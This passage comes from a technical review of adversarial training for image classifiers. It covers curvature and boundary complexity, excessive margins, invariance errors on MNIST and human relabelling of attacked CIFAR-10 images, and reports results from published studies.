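If c = 1 and g = 1, the boundary is at distance 1 when the loss has no curvature, 0.5 when the curvature is 4, and 0.25 when it is 24, even though the slope at the image is the same in all three cases. In many dimensions, the formula gives an upper and a lower bound on the distance, which are equal if the slope points in the direction of greatest curvature. On CIFAR-10, the alignment between these two directions (where 1 is perfect) averaged 0.43 before the extra training and 0.90 after it.

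The attack results were consistent with this. At a budget of 4/255, the original CIFAR-10 network kept 38% accuracy against a one-step attack but only 0.2% against 20 steps of PGD, as one would expect if the slope at the starting point poorly predicts the slope farther away. The retrained network kept 61% and 57%, which fits a nearly straight surface, where the first step already points in the right direction.

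To find out whether flatness causes robustness or merely accompanies it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks with a direct penalty on curvature and no adversarial examples. At a budget of 8/255 and against 20 steps of PGD, the ResNet-18 results were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Curvature penalty | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |

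The flattening penalty alone produces most of the robustness and most of the loss of accuracy on unaltered images, even though these networks never trained on attacked images with doubtful labels. This fits the idea that a network loses accuracy when it can no longer change its answer over short distances. But the penalty may have other side effects, and the experiment was not designed to explain why accuracy fell.

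### More pieces between the classes

Many researchers have suspected instead that robust boundaries are more complicated. Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones, in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, define complexity as the number of flat pieces in the boundary. Nobody can count these pieces for a large network, so Kienitz et al. look for places where a robust boundary would need an extra one.

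They take a training image, say a cat, and its nearest neighbours in some other class, say 3,072 dogs (one for each dimension). A single flat surface can separate the cat from all the dogs. They then find the weighted average of the dogs that comes closest to the cat. If this blend counts as "dog", the same surface still works. If a classifier has to label it "cat", the boundary needs at least one more flat piece, because the blend lies among the dogs.

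The nearest such blend on CIFAR-10 is at an ℓ2 distance of 0.58 from its image, much less than 1.38, which is half the distance between the closest pair of training images from different classes. Of the 450,000 combinations of an image and another class, 132 have a blend within 1.38. MNIST has none, which is consistent with the small loss of accuracy that comes with robustness there.

Kienitz and colleagues showed these 132 blends to thirteen published robust networks. For comparison, they retrained the same architectures from scratch on unaltered images. The four robust networks in their main results gave the blend the same class as its original image in 79% to 94% of cases, while the retrained ones did so in 50% to 62%. They conclude that robust networks learn more complex boundaries.

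To the experimenters, most of the blends looked like strongly blurred versions of the original with no clearly recognisable object, though they did not ask any participants. A person might well decline to name a class. Most of the robust networks were at least less confident than their retrained counterparts. One had an average confidence of 0.64 on blends where it kept the original class, against 0.84 for its counterpart. Another was more confident than its counterpart, at 0.98 against 0.91.

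If a blend shows nothing recognisable, keeping its original label amounts to training on a wrong label. Kienitz and colleagues tested the effect with a looser criterion, under which a blend counts if its distance from the original image is less than half the distance from that image to its nearest neighbour in another class. They added the resulting 26,608 blends to the CIFAR-10 training set. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell when the blends carried the label of the original image and rose when they carried the label of the neighbours. On SVHN, accuracy fell with either label. The CIFAR-10 result suggests how adversarial training could reduce accuracy, but these networks trained on a fixed set of extra images rather than on attacks.

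Kienitz and colleagues go further and treat 0.58 as a limit on the useful size of a perturbation. Changing 340 of a picture's 1,024 pixels by 8/255 exceeds that limit, so the usual ℓ∞ budget does too. But the change must also point from one of a small number of images towards that image's blend, and most attacks presumably point elsewhere.

A boundary can be flatter near the images and still have more pieces overall. Suppose a straight fence with a fine ripple is replaced by smooth panels that make wide detours around several trees. The new fence looks flatter up close, but it has more turns on a map. The boundary that Mądry and colleagues drew around their squares has this kind of shape.

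There is good evidence that robust networks are flatter near the data, but it is only plausible, and still unproven, that their boundaries are more complex as a whole. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss directly at 100 images, but examined the boundary only in slices. Kienitz and colleagues inferred complexity from 132 blends and did not count the boundary's pieces, so a robust boundary could gain turns around the blends and lose more turns elsewhere as the ripples disappear. Their retrained networks also did not use the original training recipes, which may account for some of the difference.

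### How far to push the boundary

If the boundary's detours around particular images reduce accuracy, pushing the boundary less far from those images might recover it. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, argue that adversarial training causes an "unwarranted increase in the margin along certain adversarial directions". A margin much larger than ε takes up input space that belongs to other classes without making the network more robust to perturbations within ε.

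Their remedy sets an outer limit. For each training image they add a helper example, which *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) writes as

helper = x + 2 · (x′ − x)

where x′ is the attacked image. The helper lies in the same direction as the attack and twice as far out. It carries a wrong label, supplied by a network that trained only on unaltered images. The robust network thus learns to keep its answer at x′ and to change it by the time it reaches the helper, which holds the boundary somewhere between them. Curiously, this should improve agreement with people on ordinary pictures by teaching answers that people would probably reject on altered ones.

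Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report a notable gain in clean accuracy with no loss of robustness, and Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, found the same when they added helper examples to other training methods. A comparison by Wang and colleagues is a little less favourable. On CIFAR-100, they list the helper method at 59.2% clean accuracy and 23.8% under AutoAttack, while their own run of TRADES, on which the method builds, scored 55.4% and 24.5%. The gain in clean accuracy is real, but the small drop in robustness is uncertain because the two results come from different experiments.

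Two other results support the idea of a needless margin. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) found that more images acquire an excessive margin as the training budget grows, especially images near the boundary, whose attacked versions land among ordinary images of another class. A supplement to *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, by Yanyun Wang and Li Liu, reports the effect of raising the budget from 8/255 to 10/255 late in training in an existing method called ReBAT. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 82.1% to 77.6%, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack went from 50.7% to 50.9%.

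### Images that still fail under attack

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, dispute the common explanation that the remaining failures occur because the network has not learned hard images well enough. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 separately with unaltered images, images with random noise, and PGD attacks. They tested the first two networks with random noise and the third with 20 steps of PGD, all within 8/255. For each test image, they measured how much the perturbation changed the network's ten class scores. They averaged these changes separately for the perturbed images the network classified correctly and those it misclassified.

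Wang and Liu call these scores the model's "perception". The word refers only to numbers inside the network, and no person looked at the images for the experiment.

In the networks without adversarial training, the scores changed more on the failures than on the successes, as one would expect, but in the adversarially trained network they changed less. The same pattern appeared with larger networks and on other datasets. Since the training objective rewards stable scores, Wang and Liu conclude that the network has already learned the failures "better", and that the boundary lies too close to them. They attribute this to excessive learning, which they think makes the network treat the perturbation as noise and so lose information that could have moved the boundary to a better place.

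The measurement shows that the boundary runs close to the images on which the network fails, but it doesn't establish that too much training put it there. An image whose top two scores are almost tied changes class after a tiny change in score, while an image with a wide lead can undergo a large change and keep its class. Sorting images by outcome therefore tends to put small changes among the failures even if the network has learned nothing to excess. The failures also include images that the network misclassified before any attack, which needed no change in score to count as failures. The adversarially trained baseline had an ordinary error of 17% and a robust error of 49%, so these images made up about a third of its failures.

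Wang and Liu's remedy is a penalty that makes the scores change in proportion to how far an image moves towards its attacked version. Adding it to PGD training on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy from 82.9% to 83.2% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 48.0%. Adding it to another method, MART, lowered clean accuracy from 77.9% to 75.4%. The first result shows that the two accuracies can rise together, but it is too small to settle what causes the trade-off.

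*Robust Alignment* comes closer to a direct test because Wang and colleagues varied the training perturbation for images near the boundary separately from the rest. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. They counted an image as near the boundary if the network classified it correctly but an attack of 0.8/255 could change the classification. In separate runs, they reduced the training perturbation to 0.8/255 or to zero, either for the near images or for the others.

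Reducing the perturbation size for images near the boundary had almost no effect on robustness, while clean accuracy varied with the size and was better at a suitable one. Reducing it for the other images badly damaged robustness. Using the full perturbation on images near the boundary therefore seems to lower accuracy on ordinary images without making the network more robust. This supports the complaint about excessive margins, though Wang and colleagues did not measure margins. They describe a mismatch between changes in the input and changes in the network's internal representation, which they also call its perception, meaning the network's own and not a human's.

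Part of the explanation may be that an image misclassified at a tenth of the perturbation budget is unlikely to be classified correctly at the full budget even after more training, so it counts as a robust failure either way. Images this close to the boundary may also be few, in which case the result would apply only to a narrow band and would not justify smaller perturbations in general. Results from earlier methods fit this reading. In the figures that Wang and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10, MMA, which adapts the budget to each image, reached 85.5% clean accuracy but only 37.2% under AutoAttack. GAIRAT, which gives images near the boundary extra weight, scored 78.7% and 37.7%. PGD training with averaged weights did better than GAIRAT on both measures, with 83.5% and 49.9%.

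The full method in *Robust Alignment* combines a smaller perturbation for near images with a second penalty, so its results do not show how much each part contributes. With a ResNet-18, it reached 83.7% clean accuracy and 47.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 82.9% and 46.7% for plain PGD training. With a larger network, the two methods had almost the same clean accuracy, about 87.5%.

### Disagreement with people on easy pictures

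These remedies recover little of the missing accuracy. A ResNet-18 with standard training matches the human label on about 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, while the improved robust versions match it on about 84%.

Such a disagreement can be excusable on an attacked image, because the attack may have changed what people see. It is not excusable on an unaltered image, except for the few on which people disagree among themselves. When people firmly place an unaltered image on one side and the network puts it on the other, adversarial training has moved the boundary across that image and so away from the human boundary. The same training also corrects many answers on slightly altered images, where the standard network disagrees with people far more often. A network can therefore move closer to people in one part of image space and farther from them in another, and a single accuracy figure measures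 only one of these changes.

Clean accuracy is a coarse measure of agreement with people. It treats labelling a cat "dog" and labelling a truck "bird" as equal mistakes, although people would find the first far easier to understand. It also doesn't show whether the robust network's extra mistakes fall on pictures that people find difficult. The human judgments that Peterson and colleagues collected on the CIFAR-10 test images could be used to check this. If the extra mistakes were mainly on pictures where people disagree, the robust boundary would be only slightly misplaced. If they were on pictures that everyone labels alike, the network would be using different evidence from people, even if its answers were stable.

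## Handwritten digits that change class for people but not for the robust network

A few faint strokes can turn a 3 into an 8, and on MNIST these changes can fall within the perturbation limits that researchers use for adversarial training. Because the training keeps the original label, the network learns to answer "3" anyway. Tramèr and colleagues made such digits and asked people what they saw. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4, people saw most of the hand-altered digits as a different class, while a provably robust network kept its original answers.

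### Sensitivity errors and invariance errors

Let f(x) be the network's answer for an image x, and h(x) the label that most people give it. Suppose both are y, and let x′ be an altered version of x within the budget. The network can then go wrong in two ways:

- In a **sensitivity error**, f(x′) differs from y although h(x′) is still y. The network's answer changes and people's does not. Ordinary adversarial examples cause this error.
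- In an **invariance error**, f(x′) is still y although h(x′) has changed. Invariance examples cause this one.

Robust accuracy compares the network's answer only with the original label y, so it counts an invariance error as correct and penalises a network that changes its answer when people do.

Standard networks also make invariance errors if the image can change by any amount. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, using a network that can run in reverse. It turns an ImageNet photograph into an equally long list of numbers without losing information, and uses only 1,000 of them as class scores. They combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph but had exactly the class scores of the first.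 The network's error rate on ordinary images was 29.5%, similar to the 30.4% of a ResNet-18. A gradient search produced similar images for a conventional ResNet-152.

However, Jacobsen and colleagues acknowledge that with no distance limit, the same picture can count as either a sensitivity error or an invariance error. If a network labels a picture of a dog "goose", that is a sensitivity error if the picture began as a photograph of a dog, and an invariance error if it began as a photograph of a goose. Tramèr and colleagues limited the distance from the starting image, which ties each invariance error to the ε-ball where adversarial training trains the network to give the same answer.

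### Why no single budget avoids both errors

Tramèr and colleagues begin with the smallest change to an image that alters its human label, and they call the size of that change ε*. If pixel distance matched human similarity, every change that left the human label the same would be smaller than ε*, and a perturbation budget just below ε* would cover all of them.

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) explains that pixel distance can be large between images that people see as similar and small between images they see as different. Slightly shifting or rotating a small photograph of a dog or a horse leaves it easy to recognise, yet in the paper's two examples the ℓ∞ distance is at least 0.87 out of a possible 1. When Sharif and colleagues altered about 4% of the pixels in MNIST digits, roughly 31 of 784, people chose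 the original label only 3% of the time. They designed these digits to mislead networks as well as people, so the digits are evidence about the distance measure and not about invariance errors.

Suppose that ε* is 0.35 for some digit, and that moving the digit one pixel sideways changes some pixel values by nearly 1. The choice of budget then has these consequences:

1. With a budget of 0.3, the ε-ball contains no image that people would label differently. It doesn't contain the moved digit either, so the training does nothing to stop that harmless change from fooling the network.
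2. With a budget of 0.4, the ball contains an image that people put in another class. A network that gives the same answer throughout the ball makes an invariance error there, and the moved digit is still outside.
3. To cover the moved digit, the budget would have to be nearly 1. At a budget of 1 the ball contains every possible image, and a network that is robust at that budget gives the same answer to all of them.

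The same argument applies in general. If the distance measure doesn't match human perception, some change that preserves the human label is at least as large as some change that alters it, so any perturbation budget that allows the first also allows the second.

The first step shows only that a small budget leaves out some harmless changes. A network may still handle them, for instance because it trained on shifted digits. The second step has no such exception, because a network that is fully robust on a ball must misclassify any image in it that has changed class for people. ε* also differs between images, while a trainer usually sets one budget for all of them, so that budget can be too small for some images and too large for others. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) concluded from examples that low-contrast images change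 class for a viewer at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones.

### Building a distance that matches people

Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance aligned with human labels, to replace pixel distance, is as hard as solving the classification task. They call a distance aligned if, for every image, all images with the same human label are closer to it than any image with a different label.

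Given an aligned distance, a perfect classifier needs only one labelled example of each digit from 0 to 9. It gives a new image the label of the nearest example. If the image is a 7, the stored 7 has to be nearer than the other nine, so the label always matches the human one. Anyone who had the distance would therefore not need adversarial training to get a classifier. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 when two images are in the same class and 1 when they are not.

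The lemma rules out an easy way to get a perfect distance, but an imperfect one can still be better than pixel distance. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested several measures in a behavioural experiment, including pixel distances and distances between a network's internal activations, and found that none matched the smallest differences people could notice. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a much better result for LPIPS, a learned distance that also compares two images' activations inside a network. When LPIPS used AlexNet, an older network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, its correlation with people's judgments of adversarial examples was 0.94.

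People can notice a change in an image without changing the label they give it, though. Addepalli and colleagues found that LPIPS could not separate attacks that change an image's class from attacks that don't when it used a standard AlexNet, but separated them well when it used an adversarially trained network. This fits the lemma, since the useful distances come from networks that have already learned much of the classification task, and their quality depends on what those networks learned.

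### The MNIST study

Tramèr and colleagues made invariance examples both automatically and by hand. The automatic method looks for a training image of another class that is close to the starting digit, after small adjustments such as realignment, and changes the digit towards it within the budget. The alignment alone takes minutes per image, according to *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023). For the handmade set, people altered digits in a pixel editor.

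Forty evaluators then labelled the results. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, the human label changed for 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the hand-made ones. The hand-made figure better indicates how often the ε-balls contain label-changing images, because an automatic search can miss them. At this budget, the ball around a typical MNIST digit evidently crosses the human boundary.

A standard network agreed with the new human labels more often than the robust networks did on the examples that had changed class for people. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at several budgets and found that agreement with people on invariance examples fell as the training budget grew. This second comparison is more convincing because it varies the strength of one training method, whereas different robust networks may also differ in architecture and other ways.

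Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, repeated the comparison with a small convolutional network and the 100 hand-made digits. After ordinary training, the network agreed with people on 80.0% of them. After adversarial training with a budget of 0.3, it agreed on 57.9%, while its accuracy under PGD attack rose from 0% to 88.9%. They compared only one network of each kind, but a 22-point difference is large even for a test set this small.

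MNIST makes it easy for a network to ignore such changes. Most pixels are close to 0 (background) or 1 (ink). With a budget of 0.4, an attack can add a stroke with a brightness of 0.4, which a person can see clearly, or fade an existing stroke to 0.6. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 would undo both changes. A network that does something similar in its first layer can resist nearly every attack within the budget, but it will also ignore anything a person draws in grey.

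### A certified network

Some networks come with a certificate, a proof that no change within the budget can alter the answer for a given image. The simplest method lets every pixel vary by the full budget and computes a range that must contain each value in the network's first layer. It uses these ranges to compute ranges for the next layer, and so on up to the class scores. If the correct class's range lies entirely above every other class's range, the answer cannot change.

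Tramèr and colleagues tested a published MNIST network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4, which means that for at least 87% of the test images, the network gives the correct label and keeps it under any change within that budget. On their altered digits, the network agreed with the labels people gave for 63% of the automatically generated examples and 12% of the hand-made ones. Balasubramanian and colleagues, describing the same test, put the agreement at 60%.

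In both cases, the network's agreement with people was close to the share of examples on which people had kept the original label (63% for the automatic examples and 12% for the hand-made ones). We would expect this if the network hardly ever changed its answer, and so matched people's labels only when the alteration hadn't changed them.

The proof is still valid, because it guarantees only that the network's answer stays constant within the ball, and the network's answer does stay constant. But the assumption that the original label is correct throughout the ball is false. Attacks such as AutoAttack can't detect this error either.

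### Overly robust features

The certified network classifies ordinary digits well, so the features it relies on must predict the label in the dataset. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a toy model in which one feature is overly robust, meaning that it predicts the label, but reversing it takes a larger change to the input than changing the label a person would give.

Each "image" has two features:

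- Feature A determines the human label. It is +0.5 for one class and −0.5 for the other, so a change of slightly more than 0.5 alters what people see.
- Feature B has nothing to do with the human label, but in the collected data it has the same sign as A 99% of the time. Its values are +1 and −1, so reversing it takes a change of more than 1.

If an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.75, they can push feature A from +0.5 to −0.25, but they can lower feature B only from +1 to 0.25, which leaves its sign unchanged.

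| Classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (ℓ∞, 0.75) | Agreement with people after A is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Feature B | 99% | 99% | 1% |

The classifier that uses A agrees with people on every image, attacked or not, but its robust accuracy is zero. Adversarial training selects the classifier that uses B, because the attacker can always flip A's sign during training. With a budget below 0.5, the attacker could not flip A's sign, and a classifier that uses A would always be right.

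The classifier that uses B also does well on the test set, because the test images come from the same source as the training images and B matches A in 99% of them too. Only images in which A and B disagree would reveal that the classifier relies on B, and the dataset contains hardly any. On MNIST, the pattern of bold strokes may be the equivalent of B. Ordinary digits rarely have a faint grey stroke that decides the class, so ignoring grey strokes barely lowers a network's test accuracy.

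In Tsipras and colleagues' example, by contrast, the robust feature was the one a human-like classifier should use. A feature's resistance to attack does not show whether people use it. That resistance helps the network agree with people only if the human label is equally hard to change.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found a similar effect when they analysed linear regression on data with core features, which determine the answer, and spurious features, which only accompany it. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget increased reliance on the spurious features only when these had a larger scale than the core ones, as B does in the toy model. With ℓ2 budgets, reliance increased regardless of their relative scale. The size of the budget seems to matter here too, because *On the Effects of Adversarial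 Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) identified counterexamples at smaller budgets. None of this work involved human labels, but it suggests that the toy model does not depend on a peculiarity of MNIST.

### Training on more varied digits

If the problem comes from features that correlate too closely with the label, more varied training images should help. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as shifted or rotated digits, with their labels unchanged. In the toy model, copies that changed B but not A would help, because they would make B a worse predictor of the label. But augmentation can break only the associations that the chosen alterations disturb, and Tramèr and colleagues found that it reduced the networks' excessive invariance without removing it.

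Rauter and colleagues tried training on invariance examples directly. Ten people labelled 500 digits that the automatic method had altered, and the most common answer became the new label. For comparison, the experimenters also trained on 500 altered digits that kept the label of the image from which the method had started. They tested the resulting networks on the hand-made digits:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD (ℓ∞, 0.3) | Agreement with people on hand-made digits |
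|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then altered digits with original labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Adversarial, then altered digits with human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Adversarial and altered digits with human labels together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Keeping the original labels made the network agree with people much less. Using human labels restored some of that agreement, but when this training came second, the network lost much of its resistance to PGD. Mixing the two kinds of example gave the best compromise, though it matched neither the ordinary network's agreement with people nor the adversarial network's resistance to attack. Mixing would be the best choice for someone who expected 43% to 90% of attacks to be invariance examples.

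The results also fluctuated during the mixed training. After 923 rounds, the network reached 87% accuracy under PGD and 76% agreement with people, close to the best of both. Rauter and colleagues therefore suggest stopping the training early, but they chose that point using the same scores they report, so a fresh test would probably give lower ones. The experiment used only 500 labelled examples, so it is unclear how much additional human labels could reduce the trade-off.

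### Beyond handwritten digits

Invariance errors are unusually easy to find on MNIST because its images are simple and its perturbation budgets are very large. A few strokes can turn one digit into another, but they cannot turn a photograph of a truck into one of a cat. A budget of 0.4 is also almost 13 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Label changes still occur on CIFAR-10, where Addepalli and colleagues judged that they begin at around 16/255.

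The argument about ε* is general, but it doesn't establish how large ε* is. If the training budget is below ε* for nearly every photograph, adversarial training need not cause any invariance errors inside the ball. The MNIST percentages therefore can't be used as estimates for natural images.

Balasubramanian and colleagues looked for invariance errors on ImageNet without limiting how far an image could move from the original. Their method starts with one photograph, such as a goose, and changes it step by step towards another, such as a terrier. At each step it removes the part of the change that would alter the network's confidence in "goose", then makes a small correction to keep that confidence high. The final image usually looked almost exactly like the terrier, but the network still classified it as a goose with high confidence. The method worked on both a standard ResNet-50 and one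 trained adversarially with perturbations of up to 4/255.

For the standard network, these final pictures add little to what was already known, because their average ℓ∞ distance from the target photograph was only 0.046 (about 12/255), which makes them also ordinary adversarial examples of the target. For the robust network, the average distance was 0.746, far larger than the perturbations used in its training, although most pixels had changed very little.

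A second measurement shows a clearer difference between the two networks. Balasubramanian and colleagues blended a starting photograph with two of the final pictures in varying proportions. Over these blends, the robust ResNet-50's average confidence in the starting class was 0.83, compared with 0.56 for the standard one, even though the robust network was less confident about the starting photographs. They conclude that adversarial training makes the network less sensitive over regions far beyond the perturbation budget used in training. With a vision transformer, the robust version had lower average confidence than the standard one (0.59 compared with 0.68), and the robust version's final pictures kept visible traces of the starting image. Nobody asked people to label the blends, many of which would show overlapping objects with no clear class.

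The robust network did better than a standard one in an experiment that asked people what they saw. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to find pictures that differ as much as possible from a reference image while nearly preserving a network's score for one class. Twenty-five people then sorted the pictures into 12 categories. They recognised the intended class significantly more often in pictures generated using an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than in those generated using a standard one. If people still see the original class, the network is right to keep its answer, so by this test the robust network makes fewer invariance errors.

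The robust network's advantage depended on how the search measured difference. It was largest when the search changed the pixels as much as possible, and smaller when the search instead changed the activations in the network's deeper layers. Changing the activations tended to alter an object's pose or the number of objects, and it made the robust network's pictures harder for people to recognise and the standard network's easier.

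These results don't contradict the MNIST study, because they concern a different part of image space. In a related run with synthetic reference images, Tausani and colleagues found pictures at an average ℓ2 distance of 271 from their references, about 90 times the robust network's training budget of 3. Their generator also tends to produce natural-looking pictures, whereas the ImageNet search that started from a goose could end at any arrangement of pixels. A robust network may therefore treat large, natural-looking changes more as people do and still be wrong about small changes inside a ball that is too big. Neither ImageNet experiment kept its changes within the training budget, so neither measures how often the ball around a photograph crosses the human boundary. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares robust networks with people, but it uses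 images made so that two networks would classify them differently, not small changes to a labelled photograph.

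## CIFAR-10 attacks that also change what people see

On CIFAR-10, some attacks within the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 change an image enough that people put it in a different class. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the most robust CIFAR-10 network of its time, then asked three people to classify the attacked images that had fooled it. The participants judged that 727 of the 10,000 test images no longer showed their original class after the attack. Robust accuracy is still measured against the original labels, so a network that classifies these images as people do is marked wrong.

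### The most robust CIFAR-10 network

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so Bartoldson and colleagues used image generators to make 300 million more. They trained a network with 366 million weights on 500 million images, counting repeats. It reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, about three points above the previous record. The ordinarily trained network that RobustBench lists for comparison is smaller, and its clean accuracy is only about one point higher. With enough data, adversarial training seems to reduce accuracy on ordinary images much less than usual. The best ordinarily trained network still does better, at 99.5% according to *VanillaBench*.

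As of spring 2026, the network ranked just below it on RobustBench adds an operation from *MeanSparse* (2024) to the same trained weights. The modified network scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, so *VanillaBench*, which ranks by AutoAttack alone, lists it as the most robust. But an attack adapted to the extra operation reduces its score to 73.10%. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues welcome such adapted attacks and rank networks by the lowest accuracy any known attack has produced.

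*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* reports a higher figure, 76.4%, after replacing the final classifier of Bartoldson and colleagues' network. The original network scored 74.1% in the same test. The new classifier hides its gradients, so the test used purpose-built attacks, and the result can't be compared with RobustBench scores. Robust networks mostly score far lower, and the 98 CIFAR-10 networks in *VanillaBench* average 53.4% under AutoAttack.

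### What three people saw

The record network failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team classified the attacked version of each one and then the unaltered version, working at home or in their offices over several days. For each image, they used a web form to pick one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and mark their confidence as low or high. OpenAI's GPT-4, which can describe images, classified the attacked versions under similar instructions.

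People gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked images on average, and GPT-4 did so for 44%. Bartoldson and colleagues report that people's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered ones. People's accuracy on the unaltered images was therefore about 89% if the difference is in percentage points, or 85% if it is relative.

They then sorted the attacked images by a rule. An image is valid if at least two of the four classifiers (the three people and GPT-4) gave its original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. The invalid images are of two kinds:

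- **Deceptive images**, 39% of the invalid ones or about 284, show a wrong class clearly enough that most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network. In one example, a horse looks like a dog after the attack.
- **Ambiguous images** make up the rest. They show no clear object, or one that people could not agree on.

The rule is lenient in that a single confident answer keeps an image valid even if everyone else saw something different. But the rule doesn't take into account how people classified the unaltered version, so an image that was unrecognisable from the start also counts as invalid. There may be a fair number of these. The network's clean accuracy implies that it misclassified about 632 of the 2,629 images before any attack. AutoAttack normally skips images that the network already misclassifies, as an example run by Croce and colleagues shows, so people may have seen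 some of them unaltered both times.

The choice of raters is a more obvious weakness. All three belonged to the research team and knew the pictures came from attacks. The web form also showed them a running score and how often they agreed with the network. The experimenters included no images with random changes of the same size, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty came from noise alone. Noise cannot easily explain the deceptive images, though, because it would rarely lead most people to the same wrong class as the network.

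CIFAR-10 images are also only 32 by 32 pixels. A deer's head may occupy a few dozen of those pixels, and a small change to their colours can remove the evidence that the animal is a deer. The share of invalid images could be quite different for larger photographs.

There is little evidence from outside observers. Bartoldson and colleagues put 25 of the images online as the *Human Perception Robustness Quiz*, but visitors first read that such attacks trick people, which could influence their answers. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes showing two attacked images to a lecture audience at EPFL, a Swiss university. The attacks had changed a network's label for one image from "house" to "road" and for the other from "sea" to "mountain". Choosing from a short list of classes, the audience mostly agreed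 with the new labels.

This demonstration was informal. Fort gives no counts, and two hand-picked images cannot show how often the effect occurs. The network was also a different kind, which combines predictions from its own layers, and it was trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Still, the attacks stayed within the 8/255 limit, and the viewers were not researchers judging their own network's failures.

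### How the estimate of 90% works

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would classify 90.46% of all 10,000 attacked images correctly. They did not show people the 7,371 images on which the network had resisted the attack. Instead, they assumed that people would get all of these right, and added the average number of correct answers on the other 2,629:

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%

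The 1,675 correct answers are 63.7% of the 2,629 images. The same calculation for GPT-4, which got 1,160 of them right, gives 85.31%.

They also repeated the calculation without the 727 invalid images:

| | All 10,000 images | The 9,273 valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Images the network got right under attack | 7,371 | 7,371 |
| Other images people got right, on average | about 1,675 | about 1,574 |
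| Robust accuracy of the network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Estimated human accuracy | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Excluding invalid images raises the network's score by almost six points, although its answers are the same, because it had failed on every excluded image. The human estimate also rises, because people mostly got those images wrong. The gap between the two stays at about 17 points, so the exclusion makes the absolute scores fairer but does not bring the network closer to human performance.

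The human estimate probably overstates how well people would do on these 10,000 images, because they would surely make some mistakes on the 7,371 they did not see. Missing 1% of those would lower the estimate to 89.7%, and missing 5% would lower it to 86.8%.

The attack caused only some of the human errors. On average, each person made about 954 mistakes on the attacked images and 300 to 400 on the unaltered versions. The attack therefore added roughly 560 to 660 mistakes per person, about 6% of the test set. This increase is a better estimate of the attack's effect on people than their total error rate of 9.5%.

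The 90.46% figure also isn't human robust accuracy in the sense used for networks, which is measured with attacks designed against the network being tested. The people saw images designed to fool something else. Their accuracy would probably be lower if an attacker could search for the changes that most affect people.

### When the human boundary crosses the ε-ball

Suppose x is a photograph of a horse and x′ is its attacked version, which people call a dog. Both lie in the ε-ball around x, and so does every blend of the two. People's majority answer stops being "horse" somewhere between x and x′, so the human boundary passes through the ball.

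A network that classifies every image in the ball as "horse" therefore makes an invariance error at x′. The same kind of error occurred with the handwritten digits, but this one occurs at the standard CIFAR-10 budget. Addepalli and colleagues judged that label changes on CIFAR-10 begin at around 16/255, but the deceptive images show that some occur at half that distance. The two findings are compatible if the distance to the human boundary varies from image to image.

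On the deceptive images, the record network changed its answer in the same way as people, whereas the certified MNIST network kept its answer when people changed theirs. The benchmark counts these answers, about 284 in all, as errors, although they are correct by the human standard.

This doesn't mean that the network's boundary generally follows the human one. Bartoldson and colleagues looked only at images on which the network had failed. If an attack changed people's answer but not the network's, the image would be among the 7,371 that nobody checked, so the experiment cannot measure how often the network makes invariance errors. Most of the failures they did check were still failures by the human standard, because at least some people recognised the original class in the 1,902 valid images (72% of those checked).

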